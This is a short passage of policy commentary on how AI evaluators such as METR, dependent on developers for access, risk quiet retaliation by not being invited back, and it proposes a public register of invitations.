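Evaluators that depend on developers for access mainly fear not being invited back, which is less visible retaliation than a lawsuit or a closed account. A developer that doesn't invite METR to test its next model can say that it preferred another evaluator or had no time. A public register of invitations would at least show whether the invitations stopped after a harsh report.
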